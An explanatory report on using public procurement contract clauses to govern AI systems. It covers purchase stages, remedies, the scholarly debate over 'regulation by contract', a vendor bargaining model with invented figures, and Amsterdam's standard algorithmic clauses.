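# Public procurement contract clauses as a lever on AI system behavior

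## How a clause in a public contract can reach an AI system

Public procurement is the process by which a public body buys goods or services from outside suppliers. Governments get most of the AI they use this way, just as they get pencils and school buses. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities and found that five of the seven had no capacity to build AI themselves.

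A competitive purchase normally ends in a contract made up of clauses, which are numbered terms that bind both parties and that either can enforce. Some governments have begun to add clauses about the AI itself. These set out what the vendor (the company that sells the system or a service built on it) must disclose, which data it may use, how the system must behave and who may inspect it. Some governments also publish model clauses, ready-written terms that other public bodies may copy, which bind nobody until a buyer and a vendor sign them. Such clauses are attractive because a government can impose them as a customer, without passing a law. But there are many steps between the wording of a clause and the software, and a requirement can be lost at any of them.

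### The steps of a purchase

Suppose that Eastbrook, an invented city, wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about trash collection, permits and benefits. Its staff first decide which questions the bot should handle, in which languages, and what should happen when it has no answer. The city then invites bids. In the United States, buyers usually do this with a request for proposals (RFP), in which they describe what they want and ask vendors how they would supply it. If only one supplier can provide the product, an agency may skip the competition and make a "sole-source" purchase (Polsky and Doty, 2024, *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*).

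The next step is to score the vendors. A procurement specialist showed Johnson and colleagues how ten employees in her city each scored every vendor from 1 to 15 on several criteria, such as the project team's qualifications, and then met to choose three for a live demonstration.

The city and the winning vendor now negotiate and sign the contract. Each usually brings a template written by its own lawyers, so they negotiate partly over whose wording to use. Small details can matter a lot later. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor learned that the contract allowed it five support calls. After signing, the vendor delivers and the city monitors. When the term ends, the city renews, renegotiates or leaves.

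The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had to sign contracts before they could use, and therefore test, systems that vendors kept behind a paywall. Three employees told the researchers that they regretted how they had negotiated a contract, but only after harms had surfaced in use. By then the contract is hard to change. Under the general contract terms in New York City's *Appendix A* (2018), for instance, an amendment is valid only if both parties sign it, and a vendor has little reason to accept a new duty for the same money. A buyer that wants to test the system therefore has to write the test into the original contract and make payment depend on the result.

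### Condition, criterion or contract term

A buyer can put a requirement in three places, and its force depends heavily on which one.

A condition for bidding, called a "condition of participation" in the UK's Procurement Act 2023, tests the company. It may concern only the supplier's legal and financial capacity or its technical ability to do the job. A supplier that fails one condition cannot win the contract, however well it does on the others, according to the Welsh Government's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance*. Eastbrook might require bidders to have already run a chatbot for the public. That would exclude inexperienced vendors, but a vendor with a good record can still deliver a poor chatbot. The condition must also be proportionate to the nature, complexity and cost of the contract, so a city making a small purchase cannot set every condition it wants.

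A scored criterion tests the offer, and a vendor can do badly on it and still win. Say Eastbrook gives 50 points for the technical solution, 40 for price and 10 for safeguards against wrong answers. Vendor A, with almost no safeguards, scores 45, 36 and 1, for a total of 82. It beats Vendor B, which scores 40, 31 and 9, for a total of 80. The city can prevent this by setting a minimum score for safeguards and rejecting any bid that falls below it. The UK government's *Module 7* (2024), a training manual on the same Act, lists such thresholds as part of the assessment method, and buyers must state in advance whether failing a criterion disqualifies a bid.

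Conditions and criteria apply before the award. The contract governs the vendor's conduct for the next three or five years, so a promise that earned points in the bid is worth little afterwards unless the buyer copies it into a contract term. Even then, somebody has to notice a breach and act on it.

### What a clause can act on

AI clauses concern information, data, behavior and later changes to the system. The sample sentences below are invented, but a city could put any of them in a contract.

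A clause can require the vendor to disclose information about the system, such as "Before launch, the Vendor shall give the City a written description of the system's training data, test methods and known error rates." The vendor can comply without changing the system, so the clause's value depends on how the buyer uses the information. The buyer might reject the product or keep it away from tasks it handles badly. Some vendors resist disclosure. Polsky and Doty describe one that refused to share the accuracy figure for its translation software, calling it proprietary, while the agency was trying to compare the software with rival bids.

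A data clause might read, "The Vendor shall not use residents' questions, or the system's answers to them, to train any model without the City's written consent." The buyer can rarely detect a breach from outside, so the contract also needs an audit clause that lets the buyer, or an expert it appoints, inspect the system, its records or its data. Ordinary terms may not be enough. New York's audit terms cover the books, records and other evidence that the contract requires the vendor to keep, so a city that wants to inspect training logs should first require the vendor to keep them.

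A **behavior requirement** is a term about what the system's outputs must or must not be like, such as "The system shall answer correctly at least 95 percent of the questions on the City's test list; a refusal counts as a wrong answer." (A permitted-use term governs what the buyer may do with the system.) The example includes a rule on refusals because of a real dispute over counting. New York City ran a chatbot for business owners from 2023, and the city's technology office put its accuracy at over 95 percent. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the office had divided by the number of prompts recorded. Dividing by the number of questions users had asked gave 84.8 to 92.7 percent for August 2025. If a contract had required 95 percent without specifying the denominator, the bot would have passed by one count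 and failed by the other. The auditors also asked the bot the same question about business trash twice, and it refused the first time but gave a detailed answer the second, so a careful buyer would ask each test question several times.

A contract can cover changes to the system after the city tests it, with a clause such as "The Vendor shall give the City 30 days' written notice before replacing the underlying model, and shall not do so until the new version has passed the City's test." Without such a clause, a city that tests a system in March may be running a different one by June.

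A contract also binds only those who sign it. Eastbrook's vendor may well build its chatbot on a language model from a larger company that has not signed the city's contract. The city can address this with a flow-down clause, which requires the main contractor to impose the same terms on its subcontractors, but a small chatbot firm may not be able to impose terms on a large model developer.

### Remedies

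When a vendor breaches a clause, the buyer usually starts by sending written notice. Under New York City's general terms, a commissioner who finds a material breach, including unsatisfactory performance, sends a "Notice to Cure" that gives the vendor ten days, or longer if the notice allows, to fix it. The commissioner may suspend the service in the meantime. If the vendor does not fix the breach, the city must give it a chance to be heard, on at least five business days' notice, before declaring it in default and terminating the contract.

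The city may hold back payments to cover damages that the vendor owes. If the vendor defaults, the city may hire someone else to finish the work and charge the vendor for any extra cost. A contract may also set liquidated damages, a sum agreed in advance for a particular failure. This suits AI fairly well, because it is hard to put a price on one wrong answer about a housing rule. The vendor must also change the work without extra pay when its own negligence or error makes the change necessary, and this remedy comes closest to an order to fix the system.

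Federal buyers of commercial products have similar options. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *12.403 Termination* (2026), the contracting officer must send a cure notice before ending a contract for any cause other than late delivery. The government's preferred remedy is then to buy a similar item elsewhere and bill the defaulting vendor for the excess cost and related damages. The government may also end a contract "for convenience", without any breach, but it then pays for the share of work done and for charges resulting from the termination.

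Two features of these remedies weaken AI clauses. First, only the parties can use them. New York's terms give third parties no right to sue under the contract, so a shopkeeper who broke the law on a chatbot's advice could not enforce an accuracy clause, and enforcement depends on the city's willingness to act. Second, termination also hurts the buyer if no replacement is ready. Exit terms can limit this harm, and New York's require a departing vendor to hand over the records the city requests and give reasonable help with the move to a new vendor.

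### What limits a clause before anyone negotiates

Vendors sell much AI off the shelf, in the same form to many customers. Eastbrook can ask such a vendor for documents, and perhaps for different settings, but the vendor is unlikely to agree to retrain the model for one mid-sized city. These products also come with standard terms of service, which the vendor's lawyers write in its favor and which become the contract unless the buyer negotiates.

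Buyers often get no chance to change a vendor's terms because the purchase falls below a cost threshold. Below this sum, staff may buy without the full competitive process, in many places with a government purchasing card. The lowest federal threshold, the micro-purchase threshold, rose from $10,000 to $15,000 on October 1, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Thresholds save effort on small purchases, on the assumption that a low price means a low risk. That assumption is sensible for a box of pencils but not for a chatbot, which can give thousands of residents wrong advice even if it costs only a few hundred dollars a month, or nothing. In the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, purchases below the threshold went ahead on the vendor's terms unchanged.

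The other way to avoid a negotiation is piggybacking, where one government buys under a contract that another has already made and accepts its terms, usually without reopening them. In the organized form, cooperative purchasing, one state runs the competition and negotiates a contract that other states and local governments can then use. This saves a small town months of work. *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that it also locks many jurisdictions into the same wording. Whether the buyers that join get a good AI clause therefore depends on whether the lead contract has one.

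### Five stages of effect

A requirement can pass through five stages: a government publishes it, a buyer and a vendor sign a contract that includes it, the vendor complies, the AI system changes, and the change reaches other customers. People who say that a clause "works" may mean that it reached any of these stages, and evidence that it reached one rarely shows that it reached the next.

Publication is the easiest stage to prove because the text is available to read. When Eastbrook's lawyers post standard AI terms on the city's website, they complete this first stage, but the terms do not yet bind any vendor.

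The proof that a clause was signed is the executed contract with all its attachments, which can be hard to get. New York's contract with Microsoft for its chatbot sat under a master agreement that, according to the AI Now Institute (2024), is not in the public record. Where researchers can read contracts in bulk, they have found few AI terms. The Federation of American Scientists analyzed state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and classed 77 percent of provisions as boilerplate; 5.3 percent concerned transparency and 2.4 percent fairness and accountability. In Eastbrook, suppose the vendor accepts the information, data and behavior clauses but negotiates a weaker version of the fourth, under which it must give notice of a new model but the city cannot block it. The signed text, which is the binding one, would then differ from the published text.

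Buyers can require records of compliance, such as the documents the vendor handed over, dated test results and an auditor's findings, which are much stronger evidence than payment. New York paid $2.5 million to a firm hired to plan the wider web portal that included the chatbot, but the New York City Comptroller found no evidence that the firm had delivered the roadmap, detailed project plans or cost estimates its contracts called for. The technology office disagreed, saying it had held its vendors to account. Eastbrook's vendor has complied with the information clause by sending its description of training data and error rates on time, but the bot is the same one it was selling the year before.

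Showing that a clause changed a system requires running the same test before and after, then ruling out other causes. Eastbrook asks the bot its 200 questions and gets 176 correct answers, or 88 percent. It sends a notice to cure. The vendor reworks how the bot looks up city web pages, and on the second run 193 answers are correct, or 96.5 percent. Because the notice, repair and retest are all dated, they make a fair case that the clause caused the improvement. The New York chatbot also changed, but press coverage is the more likely cause. In 2024, reporters showed that its advice would lead businesses to break the law, for instance by taking a cut of workers' tips. City officials then added disclaimers, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the bot would take, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city shut the bot down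 in February 2026. Without seeing the contract, outsiders can't tell whether any clause played a part.

Checking the last stage means looking at what the vendor sells to its other customers. Polsky and Doty argue that technology companies do not want to maintain one AI system for California and a different one for New York or Texas, so a change made for one large buyer would tend to reach them all. That is plausible for a costly change to a core model, but less so for a chatbot, which a vendor can often correct with instructions or filters that apply to a single customer. If Eastbrook's vendor adds its better page lookup to the standard product, the release notes will probably mention it, and the next county's chatbot will do better on a comparable set of questions. If the vendor makes the repair only in the settings of Eastbrook's account, the clause will have improved only that city's chatbot.

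## The case for and against governing AI through contracts

Around 2019, legal scholars in the United States began to argue that governments could govern AI through what they buy. By 2023, Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, was arguing that this could not work. Both sides reason mostly from purchasing law and the incentives of buyers and vendors, and much less from what happened under particular contracts. Their arguments are most useful for predicting where clauses will take effect.

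### Buying a system means buying its policies

Wisconsin courts have used COMPAS, a Northpointe program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, when deciding sentences. A defendant named Loomis challenged this practice up to the state's supreme court. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) point out in *Procurement as Policy* that none of the courts that heard the case could determine how the program used gender, although Wisconsin forbids judges to treat gender as a sentencing factor. They also found no sign that officials had discussed the matter when buying the program, so the vendor apparently decided how it would use gender.

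Less dramatic choices also set policy. Suppose Eastbrook, the invented city, buys a tool that flags suspicious benefit claims, and 100 of its 10,000 claims are fraudulent. At a low threshold, the tool flags 600 claims and catches 80 of the frauds, so the city investigates 520 honest people. At a high threshold, it flags 100 claims and catches 40 frauds, so the city investigates only 60 honest people. Whoever sets the threshold decides whether catching 40 more frauds is worth investigating 460 more honest people. Everyone would call that decision policy if the head of the benefits department made it in a memo, but the city may never discuss it if the threshold arrives as a default setting. Mulligan and Bamberger also find policy in the choice of what a system optimizes, which outcome it predicts, which type of model and training data the developer uses, and how staff work with the result.

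Their remedy is mainly to have agencies take important design choices out of this "procurement mindset" and make them as they make other policy, with expert advice, public participation and stated reasons, rather than to write better clauses. US law exempts federal contracts from the public notice and comment required for regulations, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge an award. So although the article strongly supports the claim that purchases make policy, it only weakly supports the claim that contracts are the right place to make it. Rubenstein (2022) adds in *Retooling the Acquisition Gateway for Responsible AI* that the legal ban on outsourcing inherently governmental functions could stop an agency from leaving value-laden choices to a vendor, though he admits that the limit is notoriously fuzzy.

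Rubenstein is more hopeful about purchasing itself. His *Acquiring Ethical AI* (2021) proposes reforms at every step from planning to contract performance. Agencies would write a risk assessment before buying, ask bidders about issues such as transparency, security and bias, and consider the answers when awarding the contract. Vendors would then compete for an "ethical edge", as he puts it in *The Outsourcing of Algorithmic Governance*. Agencies also have a selfish reason to care, he argues, because they may be unable to lawfully use a system that nobody can explain.

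### Speed and size

*Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability* (Coglianese and Lampmann, 2021) makes the fullest case for clauses. A purchasing officer can add a clause to the next contract without waiting for a legislature, tailor it to one agency's use of one tool, and revise it in the following contract. A statute has to cover many uses at once and is hard to change.

Officials can move quickly partly because of the exemption from public comment that Mulligan and Bamberger object to. The same exemption lets them drop an AI clause, as well as add one, without public debate. Coglianese and Lampmann ask for public input on the clauses, but that would use up some of the time saved.

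Their other main point is that the state is a very large customer. They cite an estimate of about $500 billion a year for US federal contracts, and *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) quotes Senator Gary Peters as saying in 2023 that federal agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. According to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026), the Defense Department is the biggest federal technology buyer, and its conditions for winning contracts can become de facto rules outside the military. But only a fraction of the $500 billion pays for AI. Many separate offices spend the money, each with its own deadline, and a vendor usually deals with one office at a time.

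Coglianese and Lampmann also expect vendors to find it easier to adopt the required practices for all their clients, although their evidence that practices spread this way comes from green building rules in California. They write mainly about custom systems, which a consultant can build to an agency's terms from the start. Their argument is weaker for off-the-shelf chatbots, because the vendor has already built the product.

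### The objection to "regulation by contract"

Sanchez-Graells uses "regulation by contract" to mean making buyers do, through tenders and contract terms, what a regulator would otherwise do. He mainly criticises the UK, which left public-sector AI largely unregulated while telling public bodies to buy it "confidently and responsibly". In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he calls this a "regulatory hallucination", after the plausible but wrong answers that chatbots give. He rejects the policy's assumptions that the public buyer is superior to the contractor, and that the buyer makes the rules and the contractor takes them.

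Procurement law rests on the assumption that the buyer is in a superior position and can exclude bad suppliers and dictate terms to the rest. The buyer lacks that power where a few vendors dominate the market, where nobody sells what the rules require, or where the vendor knows far more about the product than the buyer does. EU law lets a buyer set non-negotiable minimum requirements, but a buyer who sets them high may receive no acceptable bid and have to start again, so it has a reason to set them low.

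Even a buyer that can stand up to the vendor must also control the public body that will use the system. Sanchez-Graells calls this "two-sided gatekeeping". A purchasing office normally acts as the agent of the department it buys for, but regulation by contract requires it to police that department, which may sit in the same organization and have more influence there. After signature, the department runs the contract and the purchasing office mostly watches. Suppose Eastbrook's contract requires "meaningful human oversight" of benefit decisions. The department wants claims processed quickly, and the vendor wants to save money on review screens. Both gain if they read the clause loosely, and the residents who would lose have no say in how it is read.

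Sanchez-Graells disputes the presumption that buyers make the rules, because he thinks the goals of AI policy are too general to enforce as they stand. The clause "the system must be explainable", for example, doesn't specify whether the vendor must explain each decision or only the model as a whole, to whom, or by which method. A buyer who can't settle these questions will cite an industry standard or ask the bidders to propose something. Either way, the industry decides what the clause means, a shift of power he calls "regulatory tunnelling". He makes this complaint about the EU's text in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, and has also made it about clauses from the Society for Computers and Law. The society's customer-friendly version requires explanations "in accordance with Good Industry Practice", but the parties define that phrase themselves, so a vendor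 can accept the wording and then weaken it through the definition.

When awarding a contract, a buyer covered by EU law may not assess whether a bidder complies with the conditions for performing it. The buyer can only ask for a promise, which risks "awarding the contract to the best liar". If the supplier breaks the promise, the buyer can cut the price, claim a penalty or terminate the contract. In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available* and the accompanying blog posts, Sanchez-Graells compares this with outsourced public services, where such remedies do little to improve poor quality and replacing the contractor is slow and expensive.

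He would therefore take the job from purchasing offices and give it to an independent authority, which would certify the standards and license each public body's use of AI. Orla Lynskey, who reviewed the published article for Jotwell in 2024, had expected procurement law to restrain vendors, but the article persuaded her that it would not. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reaches a similar conclusion about the United States, which she says has moved over the past year toward a model that is flexible but "profoundly inadequate".

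### How well the objection holds up

Coglianese and Lampmann anticipate the objection that this asks too much of officials, and reply that officials already negotiate over transparency. They cite Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who used records requests to obtain government contracts for algorithms. Governments had not always conceded to vendors on secrecy and data ownership, and simply requiring vendors to mark the specific passages they considered trade secrets reduced excessive claims. Mulligan and Bamberger cite the same study for nearly the opposite purpose, because only one of the jurisdictions could provide both its algorithm and details of how it was developed. The two findings are compatible, since a buyer can negotiate good terms and still not know what it has bought. But the findings do show that public buyers are not always weak, and Sanchez-Graells's argument depends on how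 often they are.

His point about rule-taking is right for some clauses but nearly irrelevant to others. If Eastbrook requires 95 percent correct answers on its own list of questions, or 30 days' notice of a new model, the vendor has very little left to define. Coglianese and Lampmann suggest that vendors should always have to disclose a system's goal, its test results and the data it used about an affected person, none of which should normally count as a trade secret. Sanchez-Graells himself treats cybersecurity as a relatively easy subject for contract terms. But a buyer that sticks to what it can measure will leave out much of what people worry about, especially fairness.

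The problem of two-sided gatekeeping is harder to answer. A partial answer is for a higher authority to require the clause, so that the department cannot waive it. Hickok and Hu (2024), in *Don't Let Governments Buy AI Systems That Ignore Human Rights*, call for such mandatory mechanisms in federal purchasing and expect them to help both before and after other regulation arrives. A procurement specialist who replied in Issues in Science and Technology's *How to Procure AI Systems That Respect Rights* thought the idea sounded wonderful in theory but was "not so simple" in practice. Sanchez-Graells also wants mandatory requirements but insists on an enforcer outside the buying organization. His position is stronger, because a rule the department may not waive does little if only the department reads the vendor's reports.

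The authority he proposes, however, would need legislation, money and the technical staff that public bodies already struggle to hire. He replies, fairly, that any doubt about its abilities applies equally to the public buyers who now have to do the work. But Eastbrook has to sign some contract while it waits for the authority, and a contract with a test is better than one without, provided the city does not mistake the clause for a full safeguard.

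### What a vendor would accept

Much of this dispute is about bargaining power, which can change quickly. In an invented example, the city of Eastbrook offers a vendor a $200,000 contract for a chatbot, on which the vendor would earn $40,000, a 20 percent margin. The city also wants the right to audit the system. Preparing for audits would require the vendor to spend a one-time $150,000 on keeping logs, documenting its training data and building a secure place where an inspector can test the system. The vendor would then lose $110,000 on the contract, so it declines. Eastbrook could raise the price to $310,000 so that the vendor breaks even, but the city would then pay 55 percent more for the same chatbot.

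Now fifty cities ask for the same audit right and refuse to buy without it. The vendor has 50 × $40,000 = $2 million in profit at stake, and complying still costs only $150,000 because it can show every city the same logs and documents. It accepts and keeps $1.85 million. Four cities would have been enough, since their contracts bring in $160,000 in profit.

This works only if the cities ask for the same thing and mean their refusal. If each city wrote its own audit terms, and each set cost $150,000 to meet, the vendor would face $7.5 million in costs and would turn them all down. If the cities would eventually sign without the clause, the vendor loses nothing by saying no. Let N be the number of cities, w the share that would really walk away, m the profit on each contract and F the one-off cost of complying. The vendor gains by accepting when

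N × w × m > F

With fifty cities, w has to be above 7.5 percent. Even this low threshold may be hard to meet, because each city would prefer that the others hold out, and a city whose current system expires next month would struggle to join them. Cooperative purchasing helps because one lead contract can set the terms for everyone.

The example also favors the cities because F is small. A clause that required the developer of a general-purpose model to retrain it might cost the developer $20 million. At $40,000 a contract, retraining would be worthwhile only if more than 500 cities were all willing to walk away.

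A vendor can also meet a clause by building a separate version for governments and leaving its standard product unchanged. Suppose the fifty cities want the chatbot to refuse any question for which it cannot cite an official source. Programming this costs $150,000. Private customers dislike refusals, so the vendor expects that changing the standard product would also lose it $600,000 in profit, for a total cost of $750,000. Keeping a second version for governments would instead add $250,000, for a total of $400,000. Both totals are well below $2 million, so the cities get their clause either way. The vendor chooses the separate version because it is cheaper, and no other customer's chatbot changes. If private customers did not mind refusals, changing the standard product would cost only $150,000, and every customer would get the new version.

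A hundred more cities would make the vendor more willing to accept the clause, but they would not affect the choice between $750,000 and $400,000 unless they made the second version more expensive to run. Coglianese and Lampmann's hope that government terms will spread to all clients therefore depends on more than the size of the government order. Either other customers must tolerate the change, or the product must be expensive to split into separate versions.

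### Where clauses should have an effect

All these figures are invented. Reasoning from procurement law cannot establish how thin a vendor's margin is, how many cities would walk away, or whether a benefits department will enforce a clause that slows it down. But it does yield predictions that evidence could contradict.

Vendors are likely to accept and comply with clauses that cost them little and that the buyer can check, such as a duty to hand over existing test results. They will probably resist a ban on training with the buyer's data only if they need that data. Numerical requirements for a system's behavior are likely to be rarer, because they put the vendor's payment at risk, but they are the most likely to change the system. Broad duties of fairness or explainability will probably be common in signed contracts, since a vendor can settle their meaning later, but are likely to change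 little. If so, anyone who counts signed clauses will overestimate their effect.

The buyers most likely to succeed are those that ask for the same terms as other buyers, have a rival vendor to turn to, and employ someone who can read a test report. A small city acting alone is likely to end up with the vendor's standard terms.

Contract clauses will probably change custom systems more than off-the-shelf ones. They will probably also change products with few customers outside government, such as sentencing tools, but those changes would reach few private customers. Vendors of general-purpose models will likely add a special setting or make a separate version for government. Changes will most plausibly spread to private customers when they and government buy the same product, the change costs little, and the private customers don't mind it.

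Sanchez-Graells's argument about two-sided gatekeeping leads to a different prediction. If he is right, even a large buyer with a precise clause will rarely enforce it when the department using the system is happy with things as they are. If he is wrong, auditors should be able to find satisfied departments that still sent their vendors notices to cure and got a better system as a result. Looking for such cases would do much to settle the question.

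## Amsterdam's standard clauses for algorithmic systems

Amsterdam has written standard terms for buying software that helps it make decisions about people. Any public body may copy them, and they later became the starting point for the EU's model clauses.

Work on the clauses began in late 2019, according to the project's own account, *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*. Some accounts give 2018, but the city's documents point to the later date. One draft, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de AI*, refers to general purchasing conditions (abbreviated "AI" in Dutch) that the city registered on May 27, 2020, so drafting continued after that date. The finished text was online by June 2021.

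Amsterdam worked on the clauses with lawyers, purchasing experts, developers and vendors, and Linda van de Fliert of the city's Chief Technology Office was the contact for the drafts. Jeroen Naves, a technology lawyer at the firm Pels Rijcken, explained the reasons for the clauses at a European Commission (2021) webinar. The highest Dutch administrative court had ruled that a public body using an algorithm must be able to explain how it reached a particular result. A city can't do that if only the vendor knows how the software works, so it has to secure the vendor's help in the contract. The city also wanted to make the many ethics guidelines for AI usable. They all called for transparency without defining it in practical terms, which the drafters of a contract have to do.

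### Which systems the clauses cover

The final text, *Modelbepalingen voor gemeenten voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen* (model provisions for municipalities), defines algorithmic systems very broadly, to include any software that automatically makes predictions, takes decisions or gives advice using data analysis, statistics or self-learning logic. A fixed formula that ranks benefit claims by fraud risk counts, even though it doesn't learn anything. This is sensible, because a crude formula can harm a claimant as much as a neural network can.

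Even if a system meets the definition, the clauses apply only when a municipality uses it to make or prepare decisions that significantly affect residents, visitors or local organizations, to enforce rules or investigate fraud, or to decide about its own staff. The fraud tool in the Eastbrook example would fall under them. Eastbrook's chatbot meets the definition because it gives advice, but the clauses would probably not apply to it as long as the city did not use its answers in making decisions. This gap reflects the age of the text, which predates ChatGPT.

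The clauses cover products, services and custom development. If a vendor supplies several programs together and one of them contains the algorithm, the clauses cover the whole bundle unless the parties agree otherwise. Van de Fliert expected this breadth to need some defending and, in the talk *Political Framework of Digital Rights for the public buyer*, advised other public buyers to discuss the definition with examples, explain why it is so broad, and hold systems built in-house to the same transparency requirements.

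### Three kinds of transparency and one parking fine

Amsterdam checks parking with scan cars, and an algorithm determines whether someone has paid for each car's parking, as Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023) describes. Suppose a vendor supplies such a system under the clauses, and a driver who is sure she paid gets a fine.

The city can ask the vendor for **procedural transparency**, an account of how the system was developed. The vendor must describe the system's purpose, the choices and assumptions behind it, the categories of data used in development, how a human can intervene, the risks it identified and how it addressed them, and who else helped build the system. For a parking system, that might include whether an employee looks at the photograph before a fine goes out, and what the vendor did about dirty or foreign license plates. The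 city may share or publish all of this information. According to the project's account, procedural transparency is mandatory in every purchase, but article 5.1 requires it only when the city asks and doesn't specify a number of days.

The driver needs **explainability**, an account of why the system reached this result in her case. Unless the parties expressly agree otherwise, the account must include the main factors behind the result and the changes to the input that would have led to a different one. The city might tell her that the camera read her plate as 12-A8C-3, that the software found no payment under that number at 2:10 p.m., and that a payment would have prevented the fine. Her plate is 12-ABC-3, so she can see what went wrong. The vendor must also supply the technical information that the city needs to defend the decision in an objection or in court, and that the driver needs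 to contest it. The vendor owes all this to the city, so the driver has to get her explanation from the city.

Her case also raises the question of how often the camera mistakes a B for an 8, which falls under **technical transparency**. This category can include the source code, the development data and how the vendor obtained it, the reasons for choosing a model and its parameters, and the system's performance. The vendor must hand this information over when the city needs it for an audit. The error rate, perhaps the most useful single fact about a parking camera, is therefore in the most protected category, along with the source code. Because all these duties begin with the contract, they do not help a buyer that is still comparing bids, like the agency that could not get an accuracy figure for translation software.

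The drafters kept technical information apart mainly to protect trade secrets. The city may request only what the audit requires, must keep confidential business information secret, and must destroy it afterwards unless the law or a dispute requires otherwise. A vendor that does not want to give the city its source code may give it to an independent examiner instead. The city chooses the examiner, and the vendor pays the extra cost.

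This protection is weaker than it looks. The city may publish an audit's conclusions despite its duty of secrecy. Article 5.4, on explainability, contains no secrecy rule and lets the city publish what it receives. Article 5.6, which a vendor's lawyer would surely want to strike, lets the city choose which rule applies when the same information falls under more than one. Read literally, these articles would let the city demand part of the source code under article 5.4 and publish it, if it needed that code to explain a fine.

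During the contract, the vendor must provide all three kinds of transparency at no extra charge, unless the parties agree otherwise. It must actually provide them, not just try to. This is a demanding obligation for a vendor that builds on another company's model. The clauses don't require the vendor to pass the same obligations on to that company, but the vendor is in breach if it cannot get the information from it.

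### Quality, data and the end of the contract

Article 4 comes closest to a behavior requirement. The vendor declares that the system complies with the law, that it developed the system according to a reasoned approach, that the system works "accurately and correctly", and that it suits the purpose the city defined beforehand. The article sets no error limit, list of test questions or method of counting. In *Toekomstverkenning consortium publieke controle op algoritmes*, a TU Delft evaluation, Nouws (2022) notes that a technician and a policymaker could read these words quite differently. For the technician, a parking system works correctly if it reads plates well, while the policymaker may also ask whether its effects are socially desirable.

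Naves told the webinar that the clauses focused on process because technical standards were still being developed. Article 6 requires the vendor to use an up-to-date risk management strategy, look for the main risks (including discrimination, loss of control by the city, and breaches of data protection), take measures against them, and document all this so that an auditor can check it. If the vendor runs or maintains the system, article 7 requires it to keep monitoring those risks, act when a measure proves ineffective, and report new risks. It does not have to report a new model, such as a replacement plate reader, if it sees no new risk.

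The data rules depend on where the data came from. If the city supplied the data for developing the system, the vendor must take reasonable measures to keep bias and errors out of it. If the data came from elsewhere, the vendor must ensure that whoever collected and processed it used a reasoned approach to prevent bias and errors as far as reasonably possible. For a system built before the contract, the vendor guarantees that it has already taken these steps. If the guarantee is false, the city has a claim against the vendor, but the guarantee does not change the product.

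Nouws objects that the clauses mostly require the vendor to share information and do not address the fact that outsourcing lets the vendor make the basic design choices. Mulligan and Bamberger raised the same concern about sentencing software. The objection is largely right. Articles 2 and 6 do cover development, but only how the vendor handles data and risk. They do not let the city decide, for example, how reliable a plate reading must be before the system proposes a fine.

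Naves also wanted buyers to start planning early for the end of the contract. The city owns both the data it supplies and the data the work produces. The vendor may not use the supplied data for anything else, and may use the new data only if the parties agree. On request, it must either return the data in a common file format or destroy it and prove that it has done so. The city pays reasonable conversion costs, but the vendor may not withhold the data during a billing dispute. The vendor's transparency duties also continue in a weaker form after the contract ends. If the driver's appeal is still pending then, the vendor must make an effort to help explain the fine, and the city must pay it a reasonable fee.

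### The register and the audit

*Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems* (Prinsen and Naves) lists four instruments for Amsterdam: the standard clauses, a governance framework, an audit framework and a public register of algorithms. *Standard launched to help cities open up about algorithms* (Wray, 2023) reports that Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first such registers at the same time, in September 2020.

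The register depends on the clauses, because the city cannot describe a system it knows little about. If the city asks, article 5.1 requires the vendor to fill in an entry in whichever register the city names. Eurocities' *Algorithm transparency standard* (2023) builds on practice in Amsterdam and Helsinki to give registers a common set of fields. If many cities used it, a vendor could prepare its answers once and reuse them.

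The Netherlands also has a national algorithm register, to which public bodies contribute voluntarily. On September 4, 2025, it held 1,074 algorithms, 662 of them from municipalities, according to *AVG Onderzoek* (2025), a study by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Amsterdam's entries include one for parking control. An entry does not prove that a contract clause worked, since city staff can write the entry themselves and the city may have built the system.

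Article 8 obliges the vendor to provide the evidence that the audit framework requires. The vendor must open its documents and premises and make its staff available for interviews. The city may hold one audit per calendar year. It pays for the auditor and for some of the vendor's time, but owes the vendor nothing if the audit uncovers a serious breach. The city then writes a report and sets a reasonable period for the vendor to fix any problems. A vendor that misses the deadline is automatically in default, which under Dutch law generally allows the city to claim damages or terminate the contract.

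The final text appears to contain a drafting error. The audit report covers the vendor's compliance with the whole contract, but the duty to repair applies only to breaches of "this article", meaning article 8, on audits. Read literally, article 8 would not require a vendor to repair an inaccurate system as long as the vendor had cooperated with the auditor. A court would probably not apply the wording so literally. The earlier draft did not have this problem, and the municipality of Bergen op Zoom corrected it in its own version, *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de inkoopvoorwaarden voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen* (2025), which also gives the city the right to check the repairs.

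Amsterdam's audit office, the Rekenkamer Metropool Amsterdam, reviewed the city's controls on algorithms in 2023, including how they worked for three systems. According to the city's reply, the office concluded that the control framework, which had grown to seven instruments, adequately addressed 49 of 61 relevant risks. The city accepted all five of the office's recommendations, which included a single definition of "algorithm", clearer rules on bias and a fuller register. It also promised to clarify which instrument staff should use when, which had presumably been unclear. The reply covers the city's own procedures, but not which vendors had signed the clauses or whether the city had ever audited one.

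In 2025 the city was still looking for someone to help its departments identify and classify their algorithms, according to a job advertisement on Jobbird (2025). An advertisement is thin evidence, but it suggests that some departments may fail to attach the clauses because they don't realize they are buying an algorithm.

### Who has used the clauses

The best-documented effect of the clauses is on other buyers. According to the project's account, several Dutch municipalities, regional governments and agencies were introducing them in 2021. In 2022 Nouws judged them the most advanced of the four instruments evaluated and reported that many public bodies were interested.

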